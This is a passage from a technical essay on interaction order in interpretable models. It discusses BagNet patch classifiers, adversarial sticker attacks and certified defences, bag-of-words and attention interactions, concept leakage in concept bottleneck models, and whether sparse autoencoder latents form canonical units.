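| Lymph-node tissue, malignant or benign | 9 | 86.9% | 84.9% |

Restricting a model to adding up patches lowers accuracy by as much as 20 points, but sometimes raises it. Several of the differences are too small to interpret. The drusen test set has 498 images, so accuracies of 98.8% and 99.4% correspond to six errors and three. The colon dataset has only 100 images, so the patch model's five-point lead there is about five images. On diabetic retinopathy, a difference of 0.2 points among nearly 7,000 test images could easily be due to chance. The 3.7-point difference on macular degeneration is probably real, and Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens note that the lesions in this disease tend to be larger. Drusen, by contrast, fit easily into a 33-pixel patch.

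So the loss in accuracy seems to depend largely on whether the thing to be recognised is smaller than the patch. Restricting a model to small patches can also help when there is little data, because it removes many ways of fitting chance patterns in the training set. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applies patch-based classification to chest X-rays, notes that earlier work had shown this approach to reduce overfitting. Reduced overfitting may be why the tissue models did so well with patches of only 9 pixels.

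In the first two rows, whether 17-pixel patches hurt accuracy more on ImageNet or on ImageNette depends on how the loss is measured. They raise the error rate by 19.6 percentage points on ImageNet and by only 3.7 on ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished classes. But the patch model makes about 1.8 times as many errors as ResNet-50 on ImageNet and about ten times as many on ImageNette.

In the CIFAR-10 row, even the patch width depends on the encoder. Xiang and colleagues enlarged the images from 32 to 192 pixels wide, so a 17-pixel patch covers about three original pixels in each direction, or six to seven counting the neighbours that the enlargement blends in. The model therefore gets 85.4% of images right using pieces of the original image that are much less than 17 pixels wide.

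Proto-BagNet, the main proposal of *This actually looks like that*, builds on BagNet but adds interactions between patches. It compares each patch with ten learned examples and averages only the five best matches for each example, so whether a patch counts depends on how well the other patches match. It was less accurate than the plain sum on the drusen test set, making 16 errors, ten more than the sum.

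### What one sticker can do

An additive model makes it easy to calculate the worst case, but the worst case can still be terrible. Attackers can exploit this with an adversarial patch, a printed sticker whose pattern they have optimised to cause a wrong classification. (I.e. this "patch" is something the attacker adds to the scene, so the word "sticker" avoids confusion with BagNet's patches.)

Xiang and colleagues used such stickers, covering 3% of the pixels, to make an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. The share of local scores that favoured a wrong class rose only from 59.9% to 84.4%. But some of the local scores for the wrong class became extremely large, and a few extreme values can outweigh all the others in a plain average. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, likewise found that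 stickers tend to produce internal feature vectors of very large magnitude.

BagNet solves half of this problem, because a sticker can only affect patches that overlap it. Its patches are q pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, so a sticker p pixels wide overlaps at most (p + q − 1)/8 patches along each dimension, rounded up. A sticker covering 2% of the image is about 32 pixels wide, so it overlaps at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 patches (about 5%) when q = 17, and at most 64 of 576 (about 11%) when q = 33.

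A term of order one can still be arbitrarily large. Suppose that the 640 untouched patches favour the correct class by one point each on average. Then the sticker changes the prediction if the 36 patches it touches favour a wrong class by more than 640/36 ≈ 18 points each. Xiang and colleagues saw local scores above 20 in their attacks on ResNet-50. They did not report how often attacks on plain BagNet succeed, but they tried to prove that such attacks cannot succeed. Without masking or an upper limit on the scores, their method could guarantee a correct classification for 0% of ImageNette images, although the model classified 95.5% of the unaltered images correctly.

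An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, limits the patch scores by passing each one through a function with values between −1 and 1 before adding them. If a sticker reaches k patches, those patches can then give a wrong class a lead of at most 2k over the correct one, so the prediction is safe if the untouched patches give the correct class a lead of more than 2k. For 36 patches, that means a lead of more than 72. The clipped model is still additive in patches, because clipping acts on each score separately.

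Clipping lowers accuracy because small-patch models rely on a few high scores even in ordinary images. When Xiang and colleagues clipped the scores to between 0 and 5, the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNette fell from 99.6% to 99.0%. For BagNet it fell from 95.9% to 87.9% with 17-pixel patches and from 92.5% to 73.8% with 9-pixel patches. Brendel and Bethge had found that BagNet with 33-pixel patches was less sensitive. When they replaced each score with 0 or 1, using a well-chosen threshold, top-5 accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 3 to 4 points. The larger patches and more lenient measure probably explain most of the difference.

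PatchGuard, the defence of Xiang and colleagues, instead finds the window of patches with the most evidence for each class and leaves it out of the sum. The model is then no longer additive, because whether a patch counts depends on the scores of all the others. PatchGuard guaranteed a correct answer for 26.0% of ImageNet images against stickers covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 7.1% for Clipped BagNet. Part of the improvement comes from a special stage of training, without which PatchGuard's figure was 13.3%.

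A plain sum can also give good guarantees if the model is trained for them. In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) compute a vote of 0 or 1 for each class from each small image region and add up the votes. At worst, a sticker turns every vote it reaches against the correct class, so they subtract those votes and check whether the correct class still leads. Their model classified 86% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a guarantee for 60% against stickers of 5 × 5 pixels. The best PatchGuard model had 84.6% and 57.7% for the same sticker size. Checking all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds on one graphics processor.

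The proof uses only which regions a sticker can touch and the fact that votes are 0 or 1. It would hold for any weights in the network that casts the votes, so nobody has to understand that network, and the network's high raw order does not affect the proof. It guarantees only that one sticker of limited size will not change the label of a given image, but does not show that the network classifies new images for good reasons.

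### Words, letters and positions

Text has more natural choices of units than images do. The simplest bag-of-words model gives each word a fixed weight and scores a text by adding up the weights of its words. This model is additive in words but may be of high order in characters, because recognising a word means checking several letters together.

Take a detector that outputs 1 if six letters spell "poison" and 0 otherwise. It is a product of six conditions:

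[1st = p] × [2nd = o] × [3rd = i] × [4th = s] × [5th = o] × [6th = n]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Let each letter be either the right one or some fixed wrong one. Of the 64 combinations, only the one with all six letters right gives an output of 1, so the alternating sum is 1 and the order is six. In running text the order is eight, because the detector also has to check that there is no letter immediately before or after the word. Otherwise it would fire on "poisonous".

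When the letters are random, low-order terms account for almost none of the detector's variance. If the six letters are independent and all 26 letters are equally likely in each place, the term for all six letters accounts for 79% of the variance, and the single-letter terms together account for about half a millionth of it.

Real text is not random, so the order on the data can be much lower. For example, if the only six-letter words in the data are "poison", "prison" and "poised", an additive model in letters can reproduce the detector perfectly. The model adds 1 if the second letter is o, adds 1 if the fifth letter is o, and subtracts 1, which gives 1 for "poison" and 0 for the other two. It fails on "prised", where it gives −1 and the detector gives 0. As with the hospital's records, the interaction only shows once the data include all four combinations, with and without an o in each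 of the two positions.

Even when the inputs are words, the order depends on whether the units are positions in the text or entries in the vocabulary. Suppose a model uses only whether "poison" occurs, not how often. Its output has order one as a function of the vocabulary counts, since it depends on a single count. It has order 100 as a function of the words at 100 positions, because the effect of "poison" at one position depends on whether it occurs at any of the other 99. The table gives the order of three simple features.

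| Feature of a 100-word text | Order in characters | Order in word positions | Order in vocabulary counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often "poison" occurs | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether "poison" occurs at all | can be as high as the length of the text | 100 | 1 |
| How often "not good" occurs | 10 | 2 | not a function of the counts |

The last row shows the best-known weakness of additive models of words. Suppose a review should score +2 for "good", −2 for "not good", −2 for "bad" and +1 for "not bad". Then "not" must contribute −4 before "good" and +3 before "bad", so no single weight for it fits both. We can fix this by also treating two-word phrases as units, with weights of −4 for "not good", +3 for "not bad" and zero for "not" itself. The model is then additive again because the interaction has moved into the encoder, as it did with the sum and difference of two numbers.

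Phrases in a text are much like patches in an image. A sum over phrases of up to k words has an order of at most k in word positions, and only words in the same phrase can interact. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of positions, but only 999 of them are pairs of neighbours. A phrase model could not connect a reviewer's praise for a film with a retraction three sentences later, for the same reason that BagNet cannot compare opposite corners of an image.

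A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, most of which never occur in the training data. Instead of taking each phrase's weight from a table, one can run a language model on each phrase separately, turn its output into a score with a linear classifier and add up the scores. The result is still additive in phrases, so anyone can look up what a given phrase contributes, but each contribution comes from a deep network, as in BagNet. If the classifier is nonlinear and works on the combined phrases, one can no longer look up what each phrase contributes. Brendel and Bethge stress that a bag-of-features model is easy to interpret only with a linear classifier on top.

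Language models usually take tokens as input, rather than words or characters. A token is a common string of characters, such as a whole word or part of one. If "poison" is a single token, a detector for it has order one in token positions. If the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, produces "poi" and "son", the same detector has order two. The split depends mostly on which strings were frequent in the text used to build the tokeniser, so a detector for a rare word can have a higher order than one for a common word, for reasons unrelated to meaning.

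### Why a sum over a transformer's positions is not additive in tokens

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token position and updates these lists layer by layer. A common way to build a text classifier is to average the final lists over all positions and apply a linear classifier. The score is then a sum over the transformer's final features, with one term per position. By the last layer, the list at one position can depend on many other tokens, so its term can't necessarily be attributed to the token at that position alone.

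The mixing happens in attention, the step in which each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. If the weights were fixed, this average would be additive in the tokens. The interactions arise because the weights also depend on the tokens.

Suppose a position averages over two tokens, each either neutral (value 0) or alarming (value 1). If both always get equal weight, the result is 0 with no alarming token, 0.5 with one and 1 with two. The alternating sum is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, so there is no interaction. If an alarming token instead gets nine times the weight of a neutral one, the result is still 0 with no alarming token and 1 with two, but with one it is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. The alternating sum is then 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.8. The second alarming token adds only 0.1 because the first already had most of the weight. With more tokens, every weight depends on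 all of them, since the weights must add up to 1. A single attention layer can therefore produce interactions among all the tokens it averages over, and a language model has dozens of such layers.

The same thing can happen with image patches. In their models for retinal photographs, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens added an attention layer between BagNet's patch features and the final average. Accuracy on macular degeneration rose from 74.5% to 76.8%, closing more than half of the gap to ResNet-50. Some of that gain may be due to size, since the version with attention has 63 million parameters and plain BagNet has 16 million. Both versions give each location a score and average the scores to make a prediction. In plain BagNet, a location's score depends only on the 33 × 33 pixels around it. With attention, it can also depend on a lesion elsewhere in the same attention window, so covering that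 lesion may change scores where the image has not changed.

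## What do models that add up learned concepts show?

Patches and words are pieces of the input, so people can look at them directly. A network can also compute its own units, such as a score for whether a bird has a striped wing. A model that adds up such scores is additive in its concepts and is often nearly as accurate as an unrestricted network. But the encoder that computes the scores is usually a deep network that takes the whole image as input.

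### Every network with a linear last layer is additive

The extreme case doesn't even require a new model. Most image classifiers end in a linear layer, which computes the score of each class as

score = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ

where h₁ to hₘ are the activations of the layer before it, the penultimate layer. Like ResNet-50 in its final features, the classifier has order one in these activations. Its accuracy cost is exactly zero, because restricting it to order one changes nothing. The same is true of any network with a linear last layer, however deep it is and however many pixels interact inside it. Like the trivial encoder z = f(x), such a network has done nearly all of its work before the addition starts.

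ResNet-50's activations have no names, so nobody would call it interpretable on these grounds, but names are easy to add. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular design that computes concept scores as weighted sums of a network's activations, and then class scores as weighted sums of the concept scores. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, and with enough concepts the second can undo the first. That leaves an ordinary linear classifier on the activations, whatever the concepts are called. Terms from Roman law worked as concepts, and so did random strings such as "yeoxs", with which the model still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

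### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts in advance and the encoder learns to predict them from labelled examples. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The model has the form g(e(x)), where the encoder e predicts the concepts from the image x and the head g predicts the label from the concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts were ten clinical findings such as bone spurs, and the label was the severity of arthritis. For birds, Koh and colleagues used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it and see how the prediction changes.

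The bird model has a linear head, so it is additive in its concept scores. Koh and colleagues trained it in three ways. In independent training, the head learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of a fixed encoder. In joint training, the encoder and head learn together, so errors in predicting the species can also change how the encoder computes the concepts. The independent, sequential and joint versions identified 76.0%, 75.7% and 80.1% of the birds correctly, while a network without a bottleneck identified 82.5%.

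The loss is therefore between 2.4 and 6.8 points, but it comes from two restrictions together, because the model has to describe the bird with 112 concepts and may then only add them up. These figures don show how much of the loss comes from each restriction. Most of the loss also disappears once training on the species can alter the concepts, which is a little suspicious.

### Different heads on the same encoder

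Dubey and colleagues isolated the second restriction. They trained a ResNet-50 to predict 278 bird attributes, kept it fixed, and compared only the heads that predict a species from those attributes. One of these heads was SPAM, their sum of powers of weighted sums. In *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan obtained 278 such attributes for the same photographs by applying linear classifiers to the 2,048 features that ResNet-50 computes at each position of a 14 × 14 grid. They used each attribute's highest score anywhere in the image as its value.

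Dubey and colleagues tested the heads on CUB and on iNaturalist Birds, a larger collection with 1,486 species:

| Head | Order in the attributes | CUB | iNaturalist Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 74.5% | 39.3% |
| Neural additive model | 1 | 76.3% | 41.9% |
| Linear with all pairs | 2 | 76.2% | 42.9% |
| SPAM | 2 | 77.9% | 46.1% |
| SPAM | 3 | 77.4% | 46.8% |
| Neural network | unrestricted | 76.8% | 45.8% |

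A large enough neural network can in principle approximate anything a SPAM head computes arbitrarily closely, so the network's lower score doesn't show that larger groups of attributes are useless. The SPAM head probably scored higher because its restrictions make it easier to fit to 5,994 training photographs, only about 30 per species. The order-three head did slightly worse than the order-two head on CUB, but slightly better on iNaturalist, which has about 414,000 training images.

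The order-two head also needs fairly few terms. Dubey and colleagues found that 6% of the 38,503 possible pairs of attributes, or about 2,300, were enough for competitive accuracy, and a small team could read that many.

However, every row of the table uses the same encoder, so the comparison doesn't measure interactions among pixels. If the images are 448 pixels wide, as in the procedure of Radenovic and colleagues, each has 602,112 colour values. A single position in ResNet-50's last layer can depend on a region wider than the image. The raw order could therefore be in the hundreds of thousands with either the linear head or the unrestricted one. The end-to-end network of Koh and colleagues was 4.6 points more accurate than the best SPAM head, but it had a different architecture, and attributes missing from the list could explain the gap just as well as missing interactions.

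The same paper reports a contrasting result on the CoverType dataset, where the task is to predict which of seven types of forest covers a plot of land from 54 columns such as elevation and slope. The order-two SPAM models classified about 77% of plots correctly, compared with 97% for a neural network. The inputs here are the dataset's own columns, which no encoder has combined beforehand, so all the interactions have to happen in the part of the model that Dubey and colleagues restricted.

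Accuracy rose to 88.6% with order three, and to 94.1% when the model could learn eight curves per column instead of one. Dubey and colleagues don't report an order-two model with eight curves, so some of the 20-point gap may come from too few parameters. But an additive model with eight curves per column reached only 75.5%, which suggests that interactions matter a great deal in this dataset.

Other tables need few interactions. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, tested models on hospital records with 30 columns. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their additive model scored 0.848, their order-two model 0.855 and an unrestricted network 0.844. So models that use raw columns don't necessarily lose much accuracy. Any loss will appear in the comparison, whereas with a shared encoder it may not.

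Dubey and colleagues also tested whether people could follow the heads. Participants saw the seven most important terms behind a prediction and guessed which of two species the model had chosen. They were right 71% of the time with the order-two SPAM head, 67% with the linear head, and 65% with LIME, a method that approximates a neural network near one input. During the test they saw only the terms and not the photograph, so they could not have noticed if the score for "striped wing" had come from the background.

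### Concept leakage

Agarwal and colleagues' caveat about uninterpretable features also applies to learned concepts. A learned concept has a readable name, but its score may also carry information unrelated to the name. Researchers call this concept leakage.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct answer was always no. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's two scores. The true concepts are useless for this task, so one would expect an accuracy of 50%. The network reached 69%, which shows that the scores carried information about whether a digit was odd or even, although the encoder had never been trained to separate the two.

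This works because a score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. For example, a 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 1 does. The second network learned to use these small differences, which describe where an image lies among the others. Even concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues defined at random leaked information, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

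Tapli and colleagues recommend a nonlinear encoder, which stops the two linear steps from merging into one. The encoder here was already nonlinear, so this would not have helped. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual training objective rewards a unit for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, one unit could encode the entire input, as with digit interleaving. They propose adding a penalty for this extra information.

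Leakage also affects interaction order, because an additive head gives the encoder a reason to hide interactions in the scores. Suppose that a bird belongs to some species if it has a red wing or a red tail, but not both. This is an XOR, so no additive head can compute it from the true concepts, even with a threshold on the sum. But the encoder could produce these scores:

| Bird | Score for red wing | Score for red tail | Sum |
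|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Red wing only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Red tail only | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

All eight scores are correct when rounded to 0 or 1, so the concept accuracy is 100%. A head that adds the two scores and answers yes when the sum is above 1.3 is also always right, and it has order one. The interaction is now in the encoder, which lowers the score of a red wing from 1.0 to 0.6 if the tail is also red. If an expert replaces the scores with the true values, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the head is wrong in three of the four cases.

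Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this kind of effect in trained models. They trained encoders jointly with linear heads on tasks where a linear function of the true concepts gives the label and on tasks where it does not. The second kind of task led to more leakage in seven of nine settings, with leakage measured as extra information in the scores about the label and about other concepts. Giving more weight to concept accuracy during training generally did not offset this increase.

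In one comparison, Parisini and colleagues tested two models that predicted both the concepts and the labels of simple 3D shapes with an accuracy of 1.000. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a head trained on the true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. A model can therefore predict both concepts and labels accurately and still have severe leakage.

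### Different encoders under the same head

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, in effect reversed the SPAM comparison. They kept the form of the head fixed, as a linear function of 112 concept scores, and varied the encoder, using a ResNet-50 and BagNets.

| Encoder | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72.1% |
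| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 15.9% |

All four models are additive in concepts with the same names. Changing the encoder changed species accuracy by 56 points, while replacing the linear head with the best SPAM head changed it by 3.4 points. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that swapping networks may change more than the patch size. Still, most of these additive models' accuracy evidently depends on the encoder.

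It is less clear how much of that accuracy comes from leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the annotated attributes of each photograph, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. Accuracy without leakage could be higher, because each photograph had only one annotator and a yes or no can't express how curved a beak is. Still, classification from the ResNet-50 scores is almost twice as accurate as classification from the annotated attributes.

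The labels are part of the explanation. Koh and colleagues reduced noise by taking a majority vote within each species, so all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. If a bird's legs are hidden behind a branch, the label still gives their colour. An encoder can therefore do well by recognising the species and assigning its usual attributes. The species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so an encoder that output only the visible attributes could not reach a concept accuracy of 95.8%.

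Each BagNet score belongs to a known patch, so its source can be traced. With species-level labels, the scores for wing, body and tail attributes came mostly from the bird's head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. The score for "striped wing" therefore depended largely on the head, even though the model was additive and each score was local.

The amount of leakage also depends on the labels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy above that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts. When the annotations of individual photographs serve as the true concepts, the ResNet-50 model exceeds that predictor by roughly 35 points. With species-level labels, each species has a unique list of attributes, so a lookup table would always identify the species correctly and the same model would have no leakage.

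### When a readable head is useful

Some leakage may be worth accepting. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and that a model confined to an incomplete list will often be too inaccurate to use. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. The larger model was trained with a penalty for wrong predictions made with all the named concepts set to their true values, and it responded well to corrections.

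The larger model also used the named concepts much as the model without leakage did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starts, shared 4.45. This overlap is a good argument for using the larger model to get accurate predictions, a partial explanation and a way to correct mistakes. It is much less reassuring to someone who has to account for everything the model does, because the unnamed units contribute about 26 points of accuracy and could also contribute behaviour that nobody has checked.

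A readable head is most useful when people can check the concepts themselves. Radiologists already assess the ten findings in the knee X-rays to grade the arthritis. A doctor can look at the image, see that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, and correct the score without knowing how the encoder produced it. Koh and colleagues found that correcting some of the concepts made their models substantially more accurate than a standard network. With ten concepts, an order-two head has at most 55 terms besides the constant, so a hospital could review every term.

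Measuring the accuracy of the concepts is not enough to check them. Training the head only on true concepts prevents it from learning to read hidden signals in the scores. In the bird experiment, this independent training gave an accuracy 4.1 points lower than joint training. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another check, which shuffles the concept labels among the images and retrains the model. If the model's predictions depend on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A label-free model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly in this test.

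Saralajew and colleagues hid the evidence for a concept by blurring the relevant part of the bird in photographs given to a concept embedding model, a variant that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034, but the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, so the scores did not reflect most of what had changed inside the model.

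## Do the internal features of a language model supply a fixed unit to count in?

Patches, words and named concepts are units that people choose. A language model might have units of its own, which exist whether or not anyone has found them. Interaction order would then have one natural meaning. Researchers look for such units with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The evidence so far suggests that the latents of an SAE are better units than arbitrary directions in the same space, but they aren't unique. The same behaviour can have order one in the latents of one SAE and order two in those of another.

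### From activations to latents

At each layer and token position, a language model computes a list of numbers, its activation h. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 that is still popular in research, the list has 768 entries. To train an SAE, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the activations of one layer. The SAE's encoder then computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

Each entry of z is one latent. It is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant, and σ sets it to zero unless it is large enough. The decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of the activation:

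ĥ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a fixed direction, a vector with as many entries as h, and m is the size of the dictionary. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ plus a penalty for active latents. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents, for example 64 out of 16,384. Researchers name a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, or use a language model to do this.

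The decoder is additive, so the reconstruction ĥ has order one in the latents by design. The language model's behaviour can have a higher order, because the layers after h are nonlinear and can combine latents in any way. As with the bird attributes, the order in latents does not count interactions in the layers before h.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) contrasts SAE latents with tokens, neurons and patches, which the architecture fixes in advance. An SAE learns its units, but the analyst chooses the layer, the number of latents and how many may be active at once. Any of these choices can change the order of an interaction.

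### Six latents or nine

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the effect of dictionary size with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

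Now let the network output 1 for a blue square and 0 for anything else. In the six latents, the output is the product

blue × square

and has order two. In the nine latents, the output is simply the "blue square" latent and has order one.

The nine latents make every other behaviour additive as well. Exactly one of them is active for each picture, so any function of the picture is a sum of nine terms, each a latent times the output for its combination. An additive function of the six latents has only five free parameters: a baseline, two differences between colours and two between shapes. Most functions of the nine pictures therefore need pair terms when written in the six latents, but not when written in the nine.

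The low order doesn't contradict the result that an invertible re-encoding of n bits can't lower every function's order. Only nine of the 512 possible on–off patterns of the nine latents occur in the data, and the low order describes the function on those nine. The low order also doesn't save a reviewer any work. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a reviewer would have to check 10,000 colour–shape pairs in the small SAE, which would have 200 latents, or 10,000 latents in the large one.

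The larger dictionary is sometimes the better one. In the small SAE, a picture of a blue circle and a red square activates the latents for blue, red, circle and square, and so does a picture of a blue square and a red circle. Whether there is a blue square is therefore not a function of the six latents, much as "not good" is not a function of vocabulary counts. It still has order one in the nine latents of the larger SAE.

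Training favours the nine combinations when the dictionary has room for them. Both dictionaries reconstruct a single coloured shape perfectly, but the small one needs two active latents and the large one needs only one. Since SAEs are meant to use few active latents, a larger dictionary can score better by storing combinations of features that a smaller one already contains.

### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

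Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means the units can't be split into smaller ones. Earlier work had found latents that split as the dictionary grew. For example, one latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues asked whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones contain or also add something new.

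To find out, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE into another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for the larger model Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from the larger SAE lowers the smaller one's reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it raises the error, the reconstruction contains the same information twice, and for a proper comparison the latent should replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

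Trying all combinations would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. When they moved latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents into the one with 768, those with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent already there tended to reduce the error. There were 657 of these, about 43% of the larger SAE's latents, and adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

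Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, although the 0.7 threshold is a rule of thumb. Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for Gemma. Whatever a dictionary misses stays in the reconstruction error, and its interactions with the latents go uncounted.

Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To decompose these latents, the researchers trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents were also similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, so the large dictionary seems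 to consist partly of combinations of latents from a small one.

If a network's answer to a physics question depends on the Einstein latent, that answer may have order one in the large dictionary. In the small dictionary, the same answer may depend on the "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" latents together.

The evidence that the parts are real is moderate. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the directions, so the decomposition misses nearly half of what distinguishes them. When Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, which makes the test fairly easy. Some of the parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones,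 operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities are not part of what defines Android.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of atomic features and that researchers should choose the size that suits the task. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Interaction terms in the decoder

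An ordinary SAE has to give a compound concept its own latent if the parts don't add up to it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead let the decoder multiply latents:

ĥ = c + Σ zᵢaᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first sum is the ordinary decoder, and the other two add a direction for each pair and triple of active latents. In the paper's best-known example, "star" and "coffee" are two latents and "Starbucks" is their interaction. With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each, so the pair terms share a small number of components. The additions make the SAE for GPT-2 Small only about 3% larger.

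Koromilas and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on four language models, with three ways of limiting the number of active latents. They compared reconstruction error and how well a single latent could sort texts by topic, language, sentiment and the like. The second measure is an F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect classifier. These are the results when exactly 64 latents are active:

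| Model | Error, ordinary SAE | Error, PolySAE | F1, ordinary SAE | F1, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.04 | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 | 0.23 | 75.9 | 81.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 | 1.65 | 67.7 | 68.4 |

The F1 score rose in all 12 combinations of model and SAE type, by about eight points on average. This is probably because a latent for "star" stays cleaner if it doesn't also account for compounds that contain "star".

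Adding the interaction terms hardly changed the reconstruction error, and in seven of the 12 combinations the error was slightly higher with them. This is a little surprising, since PolySAE can reproduce any ordinary SAE by setting the extra terms to zero. Restricting the decoder to order one therefore didn't measurably increase the error. We can't infer that the activations contain no interactions, because each decoder has its own latents. An ordinary SAE can store "Starbucks" as a latent and a PolySAE can store it as a product, and both reconstruct the activation about equally well.

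So we can't use reconstruction error to tell which description matches what the network does. Koromilas and colleagues offer other evidence that their pair terms are meaningful. The strength of a pair term had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of latents in an ordinary SAE. This is a weak comparison, though, because covariance measures joint activity almost by definition. A language model also rated 70,000 of the pairs for how well the interaction matched a concept made of the two parts. Of these, 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 and were readable as compounds, but most were less clear.

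They also steered GPT-2 by adding the directions of two latents to its activations. With latents for "Canada" and "oil", the PolySAE directions made the model name the Keystone XL pipeline, while an ordinary SAE's directions made it name the Trans Mountain pipeline. This experiment left out the pair term, so it shows that the latents are useful but doesn't test the interaction between them. The largest model in the study has about two billion parameters.

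### Switching latents on and off

Stitching and PolySAE both concern how well latents describe activations. Ma and colleagues instead measured interactions in the model's behaviour. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and one token position. They removed some of the 16 contributions zᵢdᵢ from the activation, left everything else unchanged, and ran the rest of the network. They measured behaviour as a single number, such as the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one.

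This gives a function g(S) of the set S of latents that remain. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such sets, and the researchers sampled 384 of them for each prompt. They fitted a model of a given order to 256 and tested it on the other 128. Their measure, the SAE additivity residual, is the share of the variance that the best model of order r leaves unexplained:

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best order-r model)/(variance of g)

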